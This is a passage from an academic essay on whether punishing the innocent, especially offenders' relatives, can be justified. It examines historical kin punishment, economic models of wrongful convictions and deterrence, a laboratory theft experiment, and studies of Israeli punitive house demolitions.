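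Imperial China executed, enslaved or exiled offenders' families for some two thousand years, until the Qing dynasty abolished the practice in 1905. In recent years, local authorities in China tried to make fraud suspects return from abroad by threatening their relatives with the loss of various benefits. In December 2023 the Legislative Affairs Commission, which reviews regulations for China's national legislature, reported on a notice from one city district that restricted the education, jobs and social insurance of suspects' spouses, children, parents and other close relatives. The commission concluded that only the offender may bear legal responsibility for an offence, and that the notice violated the principles of the constitution. It had the notice withdrawn. The local officials presumably thought that pressure on families would bring suspects home, but the commission's objection did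 not depend on whether it would.

### What these cases prove

Stalin and the Nazis are awkward examples for critics of consequentialism, who sometimes cite them as a warning about what happens when governments judge punishment by its effects. Himmler justified punishing traitors' children by saying that they had traitors' blood, not that he was sacrificing innocent children for the general good. Soviet officials called wives socially harmful, and North Korean guards learned that class enemies passed on their guilt like a seed. A ban on punishing the innocent would not have stopped anyone who believed this. It protects a traitor's son only if officials also accept that guilt is personal and that they need evidence of it.

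Some officials considered the effects of punishing families. General Köckling wanted to imprison deserters' families because shooting deserters was not working well enough. The UN commission thought that guilt by association had been very effective at suppressing dissent in North Korea, since anyone who opposed the government had to risk his family as well as himself. But the officials who used these punishments were trying to keep an army fighting or a dynasty in power. A utilitarian has to count the suffering of the prisoners and of everyone living under the regime, and would almost certainly have condemned all three systems.

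That does not answer the original objection, which is about what utilitarianism would recommend to a decent government. Suppose a democracy announces that it will jail four close relatives of every suicide bomber for a year. Two bombers who would each have killed ten people give up, and twenty go ahead anyway. The state then imposes a total of eighty years of prison on innocent people and saves twenty lives. If there were no other important effects and no gentler way to save as many people, a utilitarian would have to approve. Whether such threats deter anyone is a factual question, but retributivists would reject the policy even if these figures were correct.

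According to the argument from abuse, officials who may punish innocent people when this seems useful will do so far more often than it is useful, and for worse reasons. The history is good evidence for this. An order about the wives of convicted traitors was soon applied to the wives of Polish workers. Wächtler's letters about an old man who might not have been "indifferent" show how little a presumption like Bentham's "complicity of affection" requires. Relatives are easy targets because the police know where they live and nobody has to prove that they did anything.

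We cannot tell how much of the damage came from lacking this particular rule, because all three regimes also shot and imprisoned huge numbers of people who were themselves falsely charged. Stating a rule also did little to prevent the punishment of relatives. Stalin had publicly denied that sons answer for their fathers less than two years before Order 00486, and kin liability was illegal in Germany when Himmler announced it. The Chinese district withdrew its notice because another institution could force it to.

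Consequentialists can also use the argument from abuse. Hare can cite it as a reason to train officials never to consider punishing an offender's family, and Hooker can cite it as a reason to put a firm ban in his code. Retributivists can welcome this support for the ban, but they would say that an official who jails a ten-year-old to make her father surrender wrongs her, even if the official is perfectly honest and does it only once.

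## Whether punishing innocent people prevents crime

Consequentialist arguments for a ban usually assume that punishing innocent people prevents little crime or causes more of it. Economists have examined this assumption, mostly by studying how the risk of a wrongful conviction affects people who are deciding whether to break the law. A few researchers have also studied whether Israel reduced suicide attacks by demolishing the homes of attackers' families. Some of these findings support a consequentialist ban, while others would give a consequentialist a reason to break it.

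### The reward for obeying the law

Suppose a man is tempted to commit a robbery. Let *s* be the length of the prison sentence, *p* the chance that he will serve it if he commits the robbery, and *q* the chance that he will serve it if he does not. Let *b* be his gain from the robbery, measured as the longest time in prison he would accept in exchange for the money. Robbing is then worth *b* − *ps* to him, and staying honest is worth −*qs*. He will stay honest if *b* is less than (*p* − *q*)*s*.

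Suppose the sentence for a crime is ten years, an offender's chance of being punished (*p*) is 0.4, and an innocent person's chance (*q*) is 0.02. Committing the crime then adds 3.8 years to a person's expected punishment. It would add 4.0 years if courts never punished anyone innocent. Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because it reduces the benefit of obeying the law. If *q* were as high as *p*, even a very long sentence would give nobody a reason to obey.

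Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, credit the economist Ivan Png with showing in 1986 that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence. This became the standard view, and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell included it in their surveys of the economics of law enforcement. In this model, convicting the innocent weakens deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty does. If the sentence is ten years, lowering the chance that a guilty person is convicted by one percentage point reduces the deterrent by 0.1 years, and so does raising the chance that an innocent person is convicted by one point.

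Lowering *p* by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as raising *q* by one point, but raising *q* affects far more people. In a town with 100 robbers and 10,000 other residents, the change in *p* lets one more robber escape, while the change in *q* sends 100 more innocent people to prison for ten years each. A consequentialist who counts their suffering will therefore care much more about the second error.

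### Convictions for someone else's crime

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that the standard model, in which wrongful convictions weaken deterrence, is right about mistakes over whether an act was illegal but wrong about mistakes over who did it. If a speed camera overestimates speeds, a driver who keeps to the limit may still be fined, so he gains less by driving legally. But he may get another driver's ticket because the camera misread a number plate whether he speeds or not, so that risk doesn't change what he gains by driving legally. Similarly, a man who commits one robbery can still go to prison for a different one that he did not commit.

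On Lando's assumptions, the robber's expected punishment is (*p* + *q*)*s* and the honest man's is *qs*. The difference is *ps*, or 4.0 years, the same as if courts never convicted innocent people. If a robber already in prison for his own crime cannot also serve time for someone else's, his total chance of prison is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. The deterrent is then *p*(1 − *q*)*s*, or 3.92 years, so wrongful convictions weaken deterrence by about a month, compared with about ten weeks in the standard model.

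Real figures for *q* are usually much lower than 2 per cent. Lando points out that with five murders a year per 100,000 people, an innocent person's chance of being convicted would be only five in 100,000 even if courts chose culprits at random. With a ten-year sentence, that risk would equal a little over four hours in prison, which would lead few people to commit murder.

The risk is greater for people whom the police habitually suspect, or whom corrupt officers target. When Sergeant Watts's officers in Chicago planted drugs on people, they were making up crimes, not blaming people for crimes that others had committed. So the standard model applies to such cases, and Lando's objection does not. Someone who expects the police to plant drugs on him anyway has less to lose by selling them.

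Lando also considers indirect effects. Police may stop looking for the real robber once a court has convicted someone else. He supposes, generously, that there is one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, and that avoiding it would lead the police to the real offender 30 per cent of the time. Ending all wrongful convictions would then raise an offender's chance of punishment by three percentage points, which adds 0.3 years to the expected punishment in the robbery example. He thinks the true effect is much smaller, partly because police who weren't still looking for the real offender would be solving other crimes.

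Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, think Lando has overlooked the more basic point that when a court convicts the wrong person, the offender goes free. In their example, an offender has a 50 per cent chance of paying a $50 fine, so the law deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the crime. If innocent people have a 10 per cent chance of paying the fine, the standard model lowers this threshold to $20. Lando restores it to $25 because offenders run this 10 per cent risk too. But if wrongful convictions reduce an offender's chance of conviction for his own crime to 40 per cent, the threshold is $20 again.

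Their reply works only if the court would otherwise have convicted the right person. In their model, the number of offenders who escape equals the number of people convicted of someone else's crime, as if every crime led to a conviction. But suppose the police catch 40 of every 100 robbers and blame ten innocent people for some of the robberies committed by the other 60. If the police would never have solved those robberies, blaming innocent people doesn't make any robber more likely to escape. Carritt's case of a crime wave in which the police cannot catch anyone is an extreme example.

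Wrongful convictions seem to weaken deterrence somewhat, though probably only a little in most places. Lando infers that society's strong wish to avoid them must have another explanation. He suggests that they are unfair or, on a narrower utilitarian view, that they harm people without any gain in deterrence. The utilitarian reason is a good one for an ordinary mistake, but it no longer applies if convicting an innocent person does deter somebody.

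### When the public believes the verdict

Punishing an innocent man can deter people who think he is guilty, as Carritt saw. In the model's terms, they mistake a wrongful conviction for a rise in *p*. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) traces this possibility to a 1982 paper by the economist Isaac Ehrlich.

Suppose there are 1,000 robberies a year and courts send 400 robbers to prison for ten years each. Officials secretly frame 20 innocent people for unsolved robberies. The public sees 420 convictions, so the average prison time per robbery appears to be 4.2 years instead of 4.0. Adding six months to each real robber's sentence would produce the same increase. Either policy adds 200 years of imprisonment, so someone who counted only deterrence and years in prison would have no reason to prefer the longer sentences, and might even prefer framing, because the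 likelihood of punishment seems to deter people more than its severity.

A consequentialist can also point out that longer sentences keep real robbers off the streets, whereas framing gives the police an excuse to stop looking for them. Norris et al. (2020), in *The criminal costs of wrongful convictions*, stress that leaving the real offenders free endangers the public and greatly adds to the harm of wrongful convictions. The state could also try to catch 20 more robbers, which would deter as many people without imprisoning anyone innocent.

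If the public found out, people would lower their estimate of *p* back to 0.4 and raise their estimate of *q*. Convictions would also carry less stigma, because frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record weaker evidence of guilt (Mungan 2017, *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*). An employer who thinks that one in fifty former prisoners is innocent may refuse to hire any of them, but he would have to reconsider if he thought it was one in three.

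These are substantial reasons for a consequentialist to oppose framing, but they concern the risk of exposure and the alternatives open to the police. The formula (*p* − *q*)*s* supports a ban only if people know or suspect that courts punish the innocent. If the practice will stay secret, the formula gives a consequentialist a reason to break the ban.

### A theft game

Crime statistics show little about how wrongful convictions affect behaviour, because they do not separate innocent prisoners from guilty ones. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore studied the question in a laboratory, with 192 undergraduates at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each student could steal €10 from an anonymous partner. A computer then fined some students €10, with known chances of error. Thieves who were fined still kept the money they had stolen.

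In the first study, 48 students with €10 each made this choice under several conditions. When the computer fined every thief and nobody else, 29.2 per cent stole. When it missed half of the thieves, 81.3 per cent stole. When it caught every thief but also fined half of the honest students, 86.5 per cent stole.

That is what the standard model predicts, but the students had an unusually strong incentive to steal. If the computer fined every thief and half of the honest students, a thief was certain to finish with €10, while an honest student finished with either €10 or nothing, so stealing could not leave a student worse off. Ordinary courts also do not convict half of the innocent population. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not its likely size outside a laboratory. It also does not test Lando's objection, because a thief in the game could not be fined for someone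 else's theft.

In the second study, another 144 students made one decision each. Rizzolli and Stanca also varied how much money they started with.

| Starting money | Error | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | Half of thieves escape | 75.0% |
| €10 | Half of honest students pay | 91.7% |
| €0 | Half of thieves escape | 94.4% |
| €20 | Half of honest students pay | 77.8% |

Among students who started with €10, fining the honest led to significantly more theft than letting thieves escape. One explanation is that people resent a system that punishes them for doing as they were told. Another is that €10 matters more to someone with less money. An honest student who starts with €10 and pays the fine has nothing left, while a thief who escapes the fine has €20 instead of €10. When Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted the starting sums to allow for this, the difference disappeared.

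The result therefore supports the consequentialist claim that wrongful punishment weakens incentives, but not the further claim that it damages people's respect for rules. An anonymous game over €10 is a poor test of the second claim, however, because someone who has watched the police frame his brother may react quite differently.

Courts may also reduce the loss of deterrence by giving innocent people shorter sentences. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that American defendants who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants. Judges may be compromising when they doubt a defendant's guilt. If innocent people served eight years instead of ten, the deterrent in the original robbery example would rise from 3.8 to 3.84 years. But this compromise would still send innocent people to prison even though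 the judge doubted their guilt.

### When offenders care about their relatives

A threat to jail an offender's relatives deters him only as far as he cares about them. Suppose he would mind a relative spending a year in prison as much as spending a fraction *a* of a year there himself. If the state will jail him for *s* years and his relatives for a total of *r* years, the threat he faces is equivalent to *s* + *ar* years in prison for him.

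When *a* is 0.5, a year in prison for his sister deters him half as much as a year for him, although she suffers just as much as he would. The state would have to add two years to her sentence to deter him as much as adding one year to his. A utilitarian should therefore prefer to lengthen his sentence, which causes half as much suffering. This argument makes Bentham's complaint about wasted punishment more precise, and it applies whenever *a* is below 1 and the state can still increase the offender's own punishment.

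But some parents would rather serve two years in prison than let a daughter serve one. Jailing her for a year would then deter her father as much as jailing him for two. A utilitarian has to count his distress as well as her suffering, which makes the total equivalent to three years in prison. Jailing him would cause two years' worth of suffering, plus her distress at losing him. If that distress were worse for her than a year in prison, jailing her would be the less harmful way to deter him. In such cases, which may be rare, the love between father and daughter would be a reason to jail her.

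The state may also be unable to increase the offender's own punishment. Suicide attackers and soldiers who defect expect to be beyond its reach, because they will be dead or abroad. In these cases *s* is effectively zero, so the whole threat is *ar*, and punishing relatives may deter someone even if *a* is small. This is the strongest consequentialist case for breaking the ban.

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson gave a different argument for group punishment in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). Members of a group are sometimes better placed than the state to identify, watch and restrain a wrongdoer. A mother may notice long before the police that her son is making a bomb. Even if he does not care what happens to her, fear of being punished herself may lead her to stop him.

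The threat of punishing an attacker's family can lead relatives to prevent the attack only if they know about the plan and can do something about it, so this gives no reason to punish a baby. A law against concealing a planned attack would give relatives a similar motive without punishing anyone innocent, though it would be weaker in one respect, because a court would have to prove that they knew. Automatic punishment of the family requires no such proof, but it also gives relatives a reason to destroy evidence once the attack has happened.

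Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson, two economists, analysed in 2007 whether a state should punish a whole group when it does not know which member is guilty. Group punishment ensures that the offender is punished, but it also punishes everyone else. Suppose one of a village's 50 adults is a thief, and an investigation has a 20 per cent chance of identifying him. If identified, he would serve ten years, so his expected sentence is two years. Jailing all 50 adults for two years without an investigation would give the thief the same expected sentence, but the villagers would serve 100 years in total.

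Even this overstates the deterrent. If each villager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody else will steal, not stealing saves him only one expected year in prison. The standard model has the same problem, because a villager who obeys the law still runs half the thief's risk of prison. A collective fine would be less wasteful than prison, since the state could spend the money on something useful, but it would weaken the reward for honesty in the same way.

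### What house demolitions did to suicide attacks

The Israeli army's demolition of attackers' homes during the second Palestinian uprising offers some evidence on whether punishing innocent people prevents crime. In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) collected data on 628 punitive demolitions between late 2000 and 2005, and on the home districts of 150 suicide attackers. They compared the number of attackers from each district each month with the number of homes the army had demolished there the month before. They controlled for lasting differences between districts and for changes in violence from year to year.

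Each additional punitive house demolition in a district was followed by about 6 per cent fewer suicide attackers from that district in the next month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, was followed by 11.7 per cent fewer. The effect faded after a month, and demolitions in one district made no clear difference to attacks from other districts in the same region.

These percentages represent small absolute effects. An average district produced about 0.15 attackers a month, so a 6 per cent reduction means roughly one fewer attacker for every 114 demolitions. About 6.5 people lived in each house, so about 740 people would lose their homes for each attacker deterred. In a district with three times the average number of attackers, about 250 would. Suicide attacks in this period killed three to four people on average and injured many more.

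The effect of the demolitions also faded oddly quickly with distance and time. A potential attacker in one district could hear about demolitions in the next, and he had the same reason to fear for his family two months later. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that the sight of a ruined house may humiliate people into inaction. Neither explanation quite matches the calculation that defenders of the policy describe.

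Arrests are another possible explanation. Benmelech and colleagues could not control for them directly because they had no data on arrests by district. They excluded cases where the army demolished a home in retaliation within a month of a suicide attack, since it was most likely to be taking other measures then too, and the estimate barely changed. Israel's Supreme Court relied on an early draft of the study in 2014 when it rejected a petition against demolitions. But a reanalysis published in 2024 concluded that the original model was misspecified and that other factors explained the apparent effect. It also concluded that arrest campaigns reduced suicide bombings.

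Benmelech and colleagues found the opposite pattern for "precautionary" demolitions, in which the army destroyed houses because of their location, such as beside a road that settlers used. An increase of one standard deviation, or about eight houses, was followed by 48.7 per cent more suicide attackers from the district. This estimate excludes Rafah, where the army demolished hundreds of houses to clear a strip along the Egyptian border. The effect was not statistically significant when Rafah was included.

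Freedman and Klor (2022), in *When Deterrence Backfires*, looked for the reason in Palestinian public opinion. Using 25 polls of about 1,200 people each, they compared the answers in each district with the number of recent demolitions there. An increase of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions lowered support for peace negotiations by 1.6 per cent and support for Fatah, the more moderate party, by 1.8 per cent. More attacks later came from districts that became more radical in this way.

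In Freedman and Klor's main analysis, punitive demolitions had no significant effect on Palestinian opinion. In a check limited to 2004 and 2005, support for negotiations fell in the four weeks after punitive demolitions, but the effect was no longer significant at eight weeks. They conclude that Palestinians saw these demolitions as aimed at attackers, even though relatives lost their homes too.

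The ban on intentionally punishing the innocent does not cover the precautionary demolitions, because the army did not impose them for anything that anybody had done. Even if they backfired, they do not show that punishing innocent people backfires. The punitive demolitions arguably violate the ban, and they may have reduced attacks. If both of the original estimates are right, a consequentialist has a strong reason to stop destroying houses for their location and at least some reason to keep destroying the homes of attackers' families.

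Israeli officials have relied more on testimony than on statistics. According to The Jerusalem Post, they say that some Palestinians abandoned planned attacks, and that some parents turned in their children, to save the family home. Udi Shani, the general who led the committee that opposed home demolitions before the army suspended them in 2005, told The New Republic that his committee had never determined that demolitions failed to deter. It had opposed them for reasons including moral concerns and public relations.

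The testimony may be true, but it is incomplete. Officials hear from people who gave up an attack for their family's sake, and are much less likely to hear from anyone who joined an armed group because soldiers had destroyed his cousin's house. In *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?*, Klor (2021) says the evidence is mixed on whether demolitions and retaliatory attacks work, although he co-wrote the most favourable study. The army has nonetheless sped up its demolitions of attackers' homes. The Jerusalem Post reported 18 in 2024 and another 23 in 2025 by early September.

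If arrests explain the fall in suicide attacks, the army made thousands of people homeless for no gain in safety, and a consequentialist should oppose punitive demolitions as firmly as a retributivist does. If the estimate by Benmelech and colleagues is right, the consequentialist has to decide how many families' homes one prevented attack is worth, and would also need to know whether demolitions led to more shootings and stabbings, which the study did not measure.
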